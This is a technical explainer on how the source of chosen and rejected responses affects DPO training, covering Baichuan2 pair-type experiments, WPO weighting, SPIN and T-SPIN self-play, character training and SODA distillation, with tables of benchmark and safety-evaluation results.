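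The model must still be able to learn from responses it didn't write. Tajwar and colleagues showed that this can work with Mistral-7B. They ran SFT on GPT-3.5 responses, then DPO on UltraFeedback pairs from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and DPO improved the model's reward score more than SFT on the chosen responses did. With a smaller Pythia model and pairs sampled from the reference policy, DPO made both responses less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's greater capacity and to the clearer contrast between responses from models of different ability. If they are right, pairs from outside the model work best when SFT has already brought the model close to the data and the two responses differ in ways it can learn.

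## What happens when the source of each side is varied separately?

Comparing a self-sampled dataset with an outside one changes both responses at once, so it can't show which side matters. Two projects from 2024 separate the sides. Yan and colleagues trained models on all four pair types. *WPO* used a fixed dataset and weighted each pair by how likely either its chosen or its rejected response is under the policy.

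### A toy model with ten responses

The toy model of Yan and colleagues has four prompts and ten possible responses. A three-layer network takes a prompt and gives each response a probability. Responses 1 to 4 are the best answers to prompts 1 to 4, responses 5 to 8 are the rejected responses, and responses 9 and 10 never appear in the preference data. The researchers first trained the network to match hand-set probabilities (0.12 for on-policy responses, 0.02 for off-policy ones) and then ran DPO for 500 epochs.

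In the self–self setting, the chosen responses became more likely at first, and the probability of the best answer peaked at about 0.6. Later, the chosen responses lost probability to the two unseen responses. Yan and colleagues found this shift milder than in the other three settings, which they attribute to the probability of the rejected responses falling more slowly.

The starting probabilities could also explain much of the difference. They add up to 1, so the lower the probability of the responses in the data, the higher that of the unseen ones. If the two unseen responses share the remainder equally, each starts at 0.02 in the self–self setting, at 0.22 when one side is outside and at 0.42 when both are. In the outside–outside setting, the unseen responses are already the most probable before DPO begins. The chosen response also has to rise further. If the other logits stay fixed,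 reaching a probability of 0.6 takes a logit increase of 2.4 from a start of 0.12 but 4.3 from a start of 0.02. Yan and colleagues noted in the first version of the paper that a higher starting probability for the training responses limits the spread to unseen ones.

The late drop in the probability of the chosen responses must come from the network's shared weights, because the best answer could never lose probability if the logits were independent.

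### Four pair types with Baichuan2

The main experiment used Baichuan2, a family of Chinese–English language models, at 13 and 33 billion parameters. The prompts came from MATH, a set of competition problems. For the self-sampled responses, the 33B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4, which was shown the reference solution, picked the best and the worst. The researchers dropped problems where all eight solutions were similarly good or bad, which left 5,826 pairs. The outside chosen responses were MATH's reference solutions, and the outside rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model.

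GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers to 2,000 MATH test problems and 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, a Chinese benchmark not used in training. The table shows the share of answers that got full marks, which required a correct result and complete, correct working.

| Pair type | 33B, overall | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE | 13B, overall | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
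| Before DPO | 44.5% | 25.7% | 79.5% | 32.2% | 6.0% | 46.3% |
| Self–self | 47.5% | 29.9% | 80.2% | 37.1% | 7.9% | 52.8% |
| Outside–self | 44.2% | 29.2% | 72.2% | 32.9% | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| Self–outside | 44.5% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 28.3% | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Outside–outside | 46.6% | 28.6% | 80.2% | 26.8% | 3.2% | 39.5% |

The overall figures for the 13B model seem to contain a mistake, because they match the separate scores only if the weights for MATH and SuperCLUE are swapped. With the correct weights, the figures are 20.1%, 23.6%, 19.8%, 17.2% and 15.9%. The pair types stay in the same order, but outside–self training now leaves the model slightly worse than before DPO instead of slightly better.

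Self–self pairs gave the best overall score at both model sizes, but the 33B results don't fully support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that mixing any off-policy data into the pairs degrades DPO. At 33B, outside–outside pairs, which contain the most outside data, came second and beat the starting model by about 2 points. They scored 0.9 points below self–self pairs, a gap that could be chance, since each overall score has a standard error of about 0.9 points with 3,072 questions. Changing either side alone from self to outside lowered the score by about 3 points, and changing the other side as well raised it by about 2. If outside data were simply harmful, changing the second side should have lowered the score further.

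The results on the separate test sets make the claim harder to defend. On MATH, the 33B model improved with all four pair types, and the differences between them are within the noise. If answers with four marks out of five also count, outside–outside pairs come first, by 38.1% to 37.5%. The losses are on SuperCLUE, where outside–self training lowered the score by 7.3 points and self–outside training by 4.7. So the 33B model still learned the task it trained on with mixed pairs, but they made it worse at mathematics on another benchmark, mostly in another language.

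The ranking below first place also depends on model size. At 13B, outside–self comes second and outside–outside last, while at 33B these two places are reversed. *AIR* (2025) is further evidence against a general rule. Its best recipe paired one response from the model with each of four outside responses. This beat both purely self-sampled and purely outside pairs, even though all the recipes had the same distribution of score gaps between chosen and rejected responses.

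### Where the probability went

Yan and colleagues also measured the average log-probability per token of the training responses, before and after DPO.

| Pair type | 33B, chosen | 33B, rejected | 13B, chosen | 13B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self–self | −0.360 to −0.363 | −0.363 to −0.367 | −0.918 to −0.968 | −0.939 to −0.998 |
| Outside–self | −1.431 to −1.273 | −0.353 to −0.425 | −1.678 to −1.627 | −0.924 to −1.229 |
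| Self–outside | −0.346 to −0.344 | −1.120 to −1.433 | −0.946 to −0.879 | −1.711 to −1.885 |
| Outside–outside | −1.284 to −1.227 | −1.145 to −1.223 | −1.747 to −1.662 | −1.711 to −1.827 |

The chosen responses lost probability only with self–self pairs, which gave the best results, so likelihood displacement was not a sign of failure here. The 33B figures also fit the KL identity, under which unselected samples from the reference policy cannot gain probability on average. The reference solutions could gain probability, and they gained 0.16 per token in the outside–self pairs. The self-sampled chosen responses hardly moved in either setting, although the identity doesn't strictly apply to them because each was picked as the best of eight.

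Yan and colleagues argue that self–self pairs succeed because their rejected responses fall slowly. Those responses did fall the least at both model sizes, but the explanation fails for the other three types of pair. At 33B, the rejected responses in outside–self pairs fell the second least, by 0.07, yet the model did worst with those pairs. At 13B, among the three types with outside data, the model did better the faster the rejected responses fell, which is the opposite of what the explanation implies.

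The source of each side also affected how far DPO separated the two responses. At 33B, the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by only 0.001 per token with self–self pairs, compared with 0.13 for outside–outside, 0.23 for outside–self and 0.31 for self–outside. If the responses have 200 tokens and β is 0.1, as in the experiment, the weight that both sides share would still be near 0.5 at the end of self–self training, but about 0.06 for outside–outside pairs, 0.01 for outside–self pairs and 0.002 for self–outside pairs. With mixed pairs, the model could satisfy the loss by learning to recognize the source of each response, which is much easier than recognizing a good solution, and after that it could learn little more from the pairs. The two matched types had the smallest gaps and, at 33B, the best scores. At 13B, however, outside–outside pairs also had a fairly small gap and did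 worst.

A more recent experiment shows that the gap can grow without improving what the model writes. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) used DPO to train a model to act as a counsellor. When the rejected responses were scripted and came from outside the model, the model learned to rank almost 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its own replies did not change, because DPO was lowering the probability of responses it was already unlikely to write. Its replies changed only when the researchers added the model's own failures to the rejected side.

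### What counts as "self" for the 13B model

Yan and colleagues trained the 13B model on samples reused from the 33B model instead of its own responses, partly because the smaller model couldn't write enough good solutions. They argue that the two models' outputs have nearly the same distribution because both learned from the same pretraining and SFT data.

The log-probabilities only partly support this. The 13B model gives the 33B model's solutions a log-probability of about −0.92 per token, much higher than it gives the reference solutions (−1.68) or Qwen's answers (−1.71). The 33B model gives its own solutions −0.36, but the difference doesn't prove a mismatch, because a weaker model may also be less certain about its own text. A direct check would compare −0.92 with the log-probability that the 13B model gives its own samples, which Yan and colleagues don't report.

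All four of the 13B model's pair types are therefore outside–outside by authorship. The type labelled self–self produced the largest overall gain in the experiment using solutions from a stronger model. This is close to the opposite of what would happen if outside data hurt. It fits better with the idea that a response's likelihood matters more than who wrote it, but the 13B model may also have gained because its chosen solutions came from a model that was better at math.

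The 33B model's pair types also differ in quality. For the self-sampled rejected side, GPT-4 selected the worst of the model's eight attempts. For the outside rejected side, the researchers used Qwen's response to each problem and don't report checking that it was wrong, so training on some self–outside pairs may have made a correct solution less likely. On the chosen side, they compared the best of the model's eight attempts with a reference solution that is correct but written in a different style. Any difference in quality on that side matters because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen response has the strongest influence on DPO's results.

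### Weighting pairs by their likelihood

*WPO*, short for weighted preference optimization, avoids part of this problem because it compares training runs on the same responses. It rests on a thought experiment. Draw a prompt from the dataset, let the current policy write two responses, and keep them only if the dataset already contains that exact pair with a label. Every surviving pair is on-policy, and each one survives in proportion to

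$$\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

Almost no pair would remain in practice. But multiplying each existing pair's loss by this product has the same effect on average and requires no sampling.

With whole-response probabilities, a handful of pairs would receive all the weight. WPO therefore uses the probability per token, as N-DPO does:

$$w(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = w(y^+)\,w(y^-)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

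A response with an average log-probability of −0.35 per token has a weight of 0.70, and one with an average of −1.43 has a weight of 0.24. With the 33B model's starting log-probabilities in the Baichuan2 experiment, the formula gives a typical self–self pair a weight of 0.49, a self–outside pair 0.23, an outside–self pair 0.17 and an outside–outside pair 0.09.

The weights change with the policy, but training treats them as constants when computing the gradient. Otherwise, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, the model could reduce the loss by lowering the weights. Since the DPO loss is always positive, making both responses less likely would be enough.

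A low probability can also mean that the model has many good ways to continue. If 100 next words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.01, and any sample from the model would look unlikely. WPO corrects for this by dividing each token's probability by

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2,$$

which is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that position. In the example with 100 words, the result is 1 for each of them.

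The same sum of squares appeared in the softmax calculation for a small downward push, so pairs with a low weight on the rejected side are the most likely to cause squeezing.

The weighting still only approximates on-policy data. An exact correction would divide the policy's probability for a response by the probability the original source assigned to it, but the source's probability is usually unknown. Averaging over tokens moves the weights further from the thought experiment.

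### Weighting by one side only

On UltraFeedback pairs, *WPO* beat DPO by up to 5.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. To find out which side was responsible, the researchers tested each response's weight alone. Weighting only by the rejected response's likelihood, $w(y^-)$, recovered most of the gain, while using only the chosen response's likelihood, $w(y^+)$, often did worse than ordinary DPO.

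The four-token example shows how the rejected weight can help. Suppose the options with probabilities 0.60 and 0.02 are wrong, and the outside rejected responses are 90% the 0.02 option and 10% the 0.60 option. Pushing them down with an average step of size 1 raises the error rate from 0.62 to 0.67. Weighting by likelihood changes the shares to 23% for the 0.02 option and 77% for the 0.60 option, and a step of the same size lowers the error rate to 0.52, close to the 0.47 reached with the model's own mistakes.

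If all the rejected responses were the 0.02 option, they would all have the same weight, and the error rate would still rise. WPO reweights the examples in a dataset but generates no new rejected responses, so it can't correct a mistake that the dataset doesn't contain. This may partly explain the gap that *WPO* reports between its method and training on the model's own samples.

Weighting by the chosen response has a different drawback. It gives the most influence to pairs whose preferred answer the model already tends to write, and the least to pairs from which it could learn something unfamiliar. Giving those pairs less weight may still be justified, since very unlikely chosen responses can be hard to learn from. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), DPO performed worse than SFT for the student models that gave the chosen responses the lowest likelihood. The paper's remedy was a round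 of SFT before DPO.

Each weight multiplies the loss of the whole pair, so the names of the variants can mislead. When the rejected-side variant reduces the weight of a pair because its rejected response is unlikely, it also weakens the upward push on the chosen response. It therefore differs from methods that weaken only the downward push, and its success doesn't show that the upward push from those pairs was useless.

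### Comparing the two designs

In the 13B results, as in *WPO*, the rejected side matters more. Replacing the 33B model's rejected solutions with Qwen's lowered the corrected average by about 4 to 6 points, while replacing its chosen solutions with reference ones lowered it by about 1 to 4. The 33B results don't show this difference. Outside–self pairs had the lowest score of all there, though they should have done almost as well as self–self pairs if it were enough for the rejected response to be likely under the model. Outside–outside pairs, which WPO would weight least, scored close to the top.

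Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. WPO can weight responses that all come from other models, so it varies likelihood without changing authorship. Yan and colleagues changed authorship, likelihood, quality and style together. The tasks also differ, since AlpacaEval 2 consists of open-ended requests and a mathematics solution is either right or wrong.

WPO's result may not carry over to tasks with checkable answers. On code and mathematics, Cai and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and picked rejected ones by their likelihood under the reference policy. Results were better when the rejected responses had lower likelihood, whichever model had written them.

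## What happens when the model's own samples are always rejected?

Outside–self pairs are easy to make if one assumes that the outside response is always better. The chosen response comes from an SFT dataset, the rejected one is sampled from the model, and nobody has to compare the two. But the label then depends only on where a response came from, so the model's good samples are rejected along with its bad ones.

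### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a training method called SPIN on this assumption. It starts from a model that has already had SFT and repeats four steps:

1. The current model, $\pi_t$, writes a response to each prompt in the SFT data.
2. The response from the SFT data becomes the chosen one, and the model's own response becomes the rejected one.
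3. A new policy $\pi_\theta$ trains on these pairs, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy.
4. The trained policy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and writes the next set of rejected responses.

The loss is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the reference policy changes every iteration. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which the new version of the model learns to distinguish the dataset's responses from the old version's. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, compare SPIN to adversarial imitation learning, where a separate network learns to distinguish generated text from demonstrations. SPIN uses the policy's own log-ratios for this instead of a separate network.

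The experiments used a version of Mistral-7B that had undergone SFT on UltraChat200k, with 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. From iteration 1 on, the training data also included the previous iteration's samples. The chosen responses, which the paper calls human, are a teacher's answers, because OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues.

One prompt is about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and suggests buses, while the SFT model made up percentages, including 55% for driving. After SPIN, the model also began with a disclaimer and gave no percentages.

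The table gives scores on three of the six benchmarks and the average over all six. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MMLU contains knowledge questions.

| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, iteration 0 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
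| SPIN, iteration 1 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, iteration 3 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for over three-quarters of SPIN's total gain, and the MMLU score fell slightly. Each iteration added less than the one before. Training longer on the pairs from iteration 0 didn't match the result of iteration 1, so generating new samples helped.

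### Why SPIN starts like SFT and then diverges

On the first step of an iteration, every pair has the same weight, and the gradients from rejected responses freshly sampled from the model average to zero, so these responses add only noise. The remaining gradient, from the dataset's responses, points in the same direction as an SFT step. Rejected responses carried over from an earlier iteration are an exception, because their gradients no longer average to zero.

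After the first step, the policy no longer matches the model that wrote the samples, so lowering the probability of those samples moves it further from its previous version. Unlike SFT, which slows down as the model approaches the data distribution, SPIN can move the model past that distribution.

A theorem in the SPIN paper shows how far. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in the dataset. If training finds the exact minimum of the loss, and the model can represent the result, then

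$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose that 60% of the dataset's answers to a question are A and 40% are B, while the model gives each half the time. SFT would raise A to 60%, and so would SPIN with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the first three iterations, the exact solution raises A to 98%. A small $\beta$ therefore exaggerates any remaining difference between the data and the model. This could be why SPIN improved a model that more SFT didn't help, although the two runs may also have differed in settings such as the learning rate.

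Another theorem shows that if the model's distribution already equals the dataset's, no other policy has a lower loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is because a pair with A chosen and B rejected is then exactly as common as the reverse. Since the loss is convex, raising A's probability relative to B's lowers the loss on one kind of pair by no more than it raises the loss on the other. If the distributions differ, there is some $\beta$ for which the model can still reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the dataset a ceiling on performance.

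The SPIN paper also concludes that the method naturally converges to this point, but its formula implies this only when $\beta > 1/2$. Each exact iteration multiplies the gap in log-odds between the model and the data by $1 - 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, the value in the last iteration, the gap shrinks by a fifth. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap changes sign and becomes nine times as large, so the next iteration in the example would take A from 98% to almost zero. Real runs avoid this because two epochs at a very low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum, so SPIN's stability depends partly on not training to convergence.

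### Rejecting correct answers

In the exact solution, a response tends to lose probability when the model writes it more often than it appears in the dataset, regardless of its quality.

Suppose a model gives the dataset's answer with probability 0.2, an equally correct answer in its own wording with probability 0.6, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. When every sample is rejected, an average first step of size 1 on the logits changes these probabilities to 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. The error rate falls only from 20% to 18%. The step lowers the logit of the model's own correct answer three times as much as that of the wrong answer, because the model samples it three times as often. Among the answers that differ from the dataset's, the share of wrong ones therefore rises from a quarter to a third. If we reject only wrong samples, the same step gives 0.45, 0.49 and 0.06, so the error rate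 falls much further and the model still often gives the correct answer in its own wording.

SPIN also trains away harmless habits of style. If the model tends to open with a greeting and the dataset's responses don't, training makes the greeting less likely. The effects of features that both sides share roughly cancel.

Xie (2026), in *Formula SPIN*, studied this problem in writing spreadsheet formulas from plain-language requests, a task where a program can check the answers. Plain SPIN's exact-match score over iterations 0 to 3 was 68.5%, 71.9%, 71.1% and 70.6%, so it peaked at iteration 1. Exact match requires the same text as the reference formula, but many formulas with different text compute the same result, such as `SUM(A1:A5)` and `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5`. Xie estimates that 15–20% of the model's formulas in each iteration differed from the reference in text but computed the same result,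 and plain SPIN rejected them all.

That percentage understates the effect, because a sample identical to the reference gives no gradient. In iteration 0 of the study's improved method, 71.4% of the samples were identical to the reference and 83.9% computed the same result. Only the remaining 28.6% that differed from the reference could change the model, and 44% of those were correct. By iteration 3, that share had risen to 51%. As the model improves, more of the rejected responses that affect training are correct, which may be why plain SPIN peaked early.

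Xie attributes the decline to contradictory gradients. One example rewards `SUM(A1:A5)` over the longer formula, and another does the reverse. These conflicts can add noise, but they needn't make a model worse on their own, because a model that matches a dataset containing both forms will produce both.

The improved method runs every formula and weights it by the result. Formulas with the wrong result get full weight, and formulas that fail to run get none. Correct formulas with different text get a weight that grows with their share of the data, up to 0.25. The table compares weights for this last group. Execution accuracy is the share of formulas that compute the right result.

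| Weight on correct formulas with different text | Exact match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| 1 (plain SPIN) | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| 0.10 | 72.3% | 85.4% |
| 0 | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| Adaptive, up to 0.25 | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Lower fixed weights gave higher execution accuracy, although plain SPIN also differs in that it trains on formulas that don't run. Dropping the correct samples gave almost the best execution accuracy but lowered exact match by nearly five points compared with the adaptive weight. Rejecting correct formulas therefore seems to teach the model the dataset's style rather than how to get more answers right.

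The advantage of the adaptive weight is harder to explain. Based on the shares the paper reports, the weight would have risen only from about 0.13 to 0.14 during training, close to the fixed weight of 0.10 that did worse on both measures.

### When the samples catch up with the dataset

SPIN can also become unstable as the rejected responses improve. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point out that if the chosen and rejected responses are identical, the loss is constant and every policy minimizes it. This applies to the spreadsheet task, where most samples are identical to the reference. In open-ended dialogue, two responses rarely match word for word. If they differ but come from the same distribution, the fixed-point theorem still favours leaving the model unchanged. However, random differences within each batch will still change the model, and little useful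 signal remains to outweigh this noise.

They also found a mismatch between SPIN's implicit reward and the probabilities the model uses to generate text. In iteration 1, the chosen response had the higher reward but the lower log-probability in nearly half of the pairs. The reward is a log-ratio that measures how much a response's probability has changed since the iteration began, so a dataset response that started out unlikely can gain a lot and still be less likely than the model's own.

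Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third response $y^0$ from the initial model and drops the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^-)\big) - \gamma \log\sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^-) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^0)\big)\Big],$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ after the first iteration. The added term prefers the latest sample to the initial model's. It partly offsets the downward push on the latest sample, and it still gives a direction when that sample has become as good as the dataset's response.

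The methods started from the same SFT model, used 50,000 UltraChat prompts, and were compared on ten benchmarks. That model averaged 38.56, and SFT on the full 200,000 examples reached 42.01.

| Iteration | SPIN | T-SPIN | T-SPIN without the initial model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 1 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 39.45 |
| 2 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 41.63 |
| 3 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 41.64 |
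| 4 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 41.79 |

SPIN's performance peaked at iteration 2 and then declined, and its MMLU score fell from 56.9 to 53.6 over the whole run. T-SPIN improved at every iteration. Dropping the reference policy accounts for about 1.2 points of the final difference between T-SPIN and SPIN, and using the initial model's samples accounts for about 1.7. Most of T-SPIN's gain over the starting model came from GSM8K and IFEval, with the IFEval score rising from 2.8 to 31.1.

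The original SPIN paper may have seen steady gains partly because its later iterations kept the previous iteration's samples, whereas this comparison used 50,000 synthetic responses per iteration. Older samples in the rejected set partly serve the same purpose as T-SPIN's third response, because the model can still learn to move away from them when its newest samples are nearly as good as the dataset's responses.

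### The authorship shortcut

As the Baichuan2 results suggested, a model may fit mixed pairs just by recognizing the source of each response. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that models acting as judges recognize their own text by cues such as word choice, and that replacing words with synonyms reduces their preference for it. DPO can fit the pairs without this kind of recognition if some feature separates the two sides and changing the parameters can make that feature more or less likely.

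Suppose the chosen response differs in style from the rejected one in every pair, but is safer in only 30% of them. Every pair then trains the model toward the chosen style. Once the style difference makes the implicit reward of the chosen responses 5 higher than that of the rejected ones, every pair has a weight below 0.01, including the pairs that could have taught the model about safety.

SPIN deliberately trains the model to distinguish authorship, but it limits the harm from this by drawing new samples in each iteration. If the model drops a habit in one iteration, its next samples no longer contain it, so the next round has to train on another difference. A single round of DPO on fixed outside–self pairs never replaces its samples, so it can keep penalizing a habit after the model has dropped it.

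Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested single-round recipes on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All six first had SFT on a mixture of general and safety data. The researchers then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts, using the same prompts for every recipe. The recipes fall into two groups:

- **Source decides the label.** The chosen response comes from GPT-4o, from a larger open model or from the existing dataset, and the model's own sample is always rejected.
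- **A judge decides the label.** A reward model picks the best and worst responses from the model's own samples, from a pool of six similar-sized models or from a pool of eleven that includes GPT-4o. The original dataset, with its human labels, serves as a baseline.

With general prompts from UltraFeedback, the choice of recipe usually changed a model's average score on five benchmarks by no more than a point or two. With prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the results diverged sharply. Each model answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of responses rated 5.

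| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over self | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger model over self | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| Dataset's chosen over self | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
| Pool of six models, judged | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
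| Pool of eleven models, judged | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Original dataset, human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Self only, judged | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

Self–self pairs gave the lowest rate for every model. Each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the order of the top three rows means little, but the gap between them and the rest is too large to be noise. A repeat with prompts from Anthropic's dataset gave a similar pattern. The gap was smaller on a cruder measure, which counts a response as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. On that measure, the mean was 77% with GPT-4o's responses chosen and 54% with self–self pairs, and Llama-2 did no better with self–self pairs.

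Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were chosen over the model's own, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but with self-only pairs it declined slowly. A pair's weight equals $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$, so a pair with a loss of 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01, and the model could learn little more from most of the GPT-4o pairs after those first steps. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. It scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0 for the GPT-4o pairs, while the scores overlapped for self-only pairs.

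Across all the models and recipes, though, attack success rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately separable. They rose again when the classifier could barely tell the two sides apart, perhaps because the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed in safety or because the labels were inconsistent.

The researchers also tried to find the cue. They started with the pairs that preferred the dataset's chosen response to the model's own, which gave an attack success rate of 51%, and removed one difference between the two sides at a time. Matching average length gave 49%, removing formatting marks gave 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 test requests, none of these is a clear change from 51%. Either the model used some other cue or several cues were each enough.

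Another comparison in the table suggests a simpler explanation. The original dataset and the recipe "dataset's chosen over self" share the same chosen responses, but the mean attack success rate is 25.7% with the dataset's rejected responses and 56.5% with the model's own. So outside chosen responses can't be the whole problem. Human labellers had judged the dataset's rejected responses worse, whereas nobody had judged the model's samples. After SFT on safety data, some of those samples were probably sound refusals, and training lowered their probability too. Similarly, in Razin and colleagues' experiment, preferring one refusal to another lowered the refusal rate.

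The shortcut and the rejection of safe samples could both contribute to the high attack success rate, since both result from labeling responses by their source. One could separate their effects by discarding every pair in which the model's own response is already safe. If the attack success rate stayed high, the shortcut would be the better explanation.

### When the old style is the target

Some applications aim to move the model away from its usual style. *Character training*, for example, gives an assistant a particular personality, such as sarcastic or caring. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, a written description of the personality, then used the teacher's in-character answers as the chosen responses and the student's ordinary answers as the rejected ones. The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The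 DPO loss also included a KL penalty and a small SFT term on the chosen responses. After DPO, each student was trained with SFT on its own reflections and conversations in character.

The descriptions listed only desired traits, but training also made the models less inclined to show opposite ones. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on a "loving" personality. Maiya and colleagues take the loss of opposite traits as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the description. Lowering the probability of each model's ordinary answers could also have contributed, as could imitating a shared teacher.

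After DPO alone, the model sometimes returned to the original model's style when the conversation began with an answer from the original model. A classifier that identified the personality of these second replies had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO and 0.86 to 0.95 after the additional SFT.

The paper reports no notable loss of capability except with a deliberately harmful personality, whose description encouraged misleading answers. But in its results, Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a personality devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one. With standard errors of about 1.2, drops of about 7 points are unlikely to be due to chance. On the same test, Llama lost 3.0 and 0.5 points with these personalities, respectively, while Gemma gained 0.6 and 2.7. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning,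 rose by more than 10 points with both personalities.

These scores were measured after both training stages, so they don't show whether rejecting the student's answers caused the changes. Character training can have side effects even without rejected responses. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models on their own samples, each to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that had the personality description in its prompt. They wanted the models to be cautious about risking resources, but all four also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over later ones.

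## Are the model's own mistakes the best rejected responses?

A model's own sample makes a poor rejected response when it is as good as the chosen one. When the sample is worse, there is a good argument for rejecting it instead of another model's mistake. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes one mistake 59% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the dataset always rejects the rare mistake. DPO can lower the log-probability of that mistake by 30, which at $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.05 even if the chosen response's probability doesn't change. The pair then has almost no weight in the gradient. But removing the rare mistake lowers the error rate only from 60% to about 59.6%, and by less if the squeezing effect moves the freed probability to the common mistake. If the rejected responses were the model's own wrong answers, about 98% of them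 would be the common mistake.

### Rejecting the student's own answers

SODA, the distillation method of Chen and colleagues, relies on this argument. In their view, a generic bad answer shows what is bad in general, but not what this student gets wrong. Before any training, the student answers each of about 192,000 chat prompts once. They then train it for three epochs with SFT on answers from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and for one epoch with DPO, using the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's original answer as the rejected one.

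GPT-4o evaluates a student by rating the student's answer and one of its own from 1 to 10. The score is the student's share of the points, so 50 means the two are rated equally. The table gives scores on 500 held-out prompts. GAD, an older method, trains a second network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and keeps sampling new answers throughout training.

| Student | Before training | SFT only | GAD | SODA |
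|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

The teacher scored 51.7 on the same prompts. Across these prompts and three other test sets, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, and it trained the 7B student in about 4 hours instead of 40. The gain over SFT is harder to interpret, because SODA also trains the student for another epoch on the teacher's answers, and there is no comparison with a student that had the extra epoch but no rejected responses.

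A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the rejected responses.

| Rejected responses | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own, from before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Student's own, resampled at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Student's own, resampled at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| From the student of the other family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |

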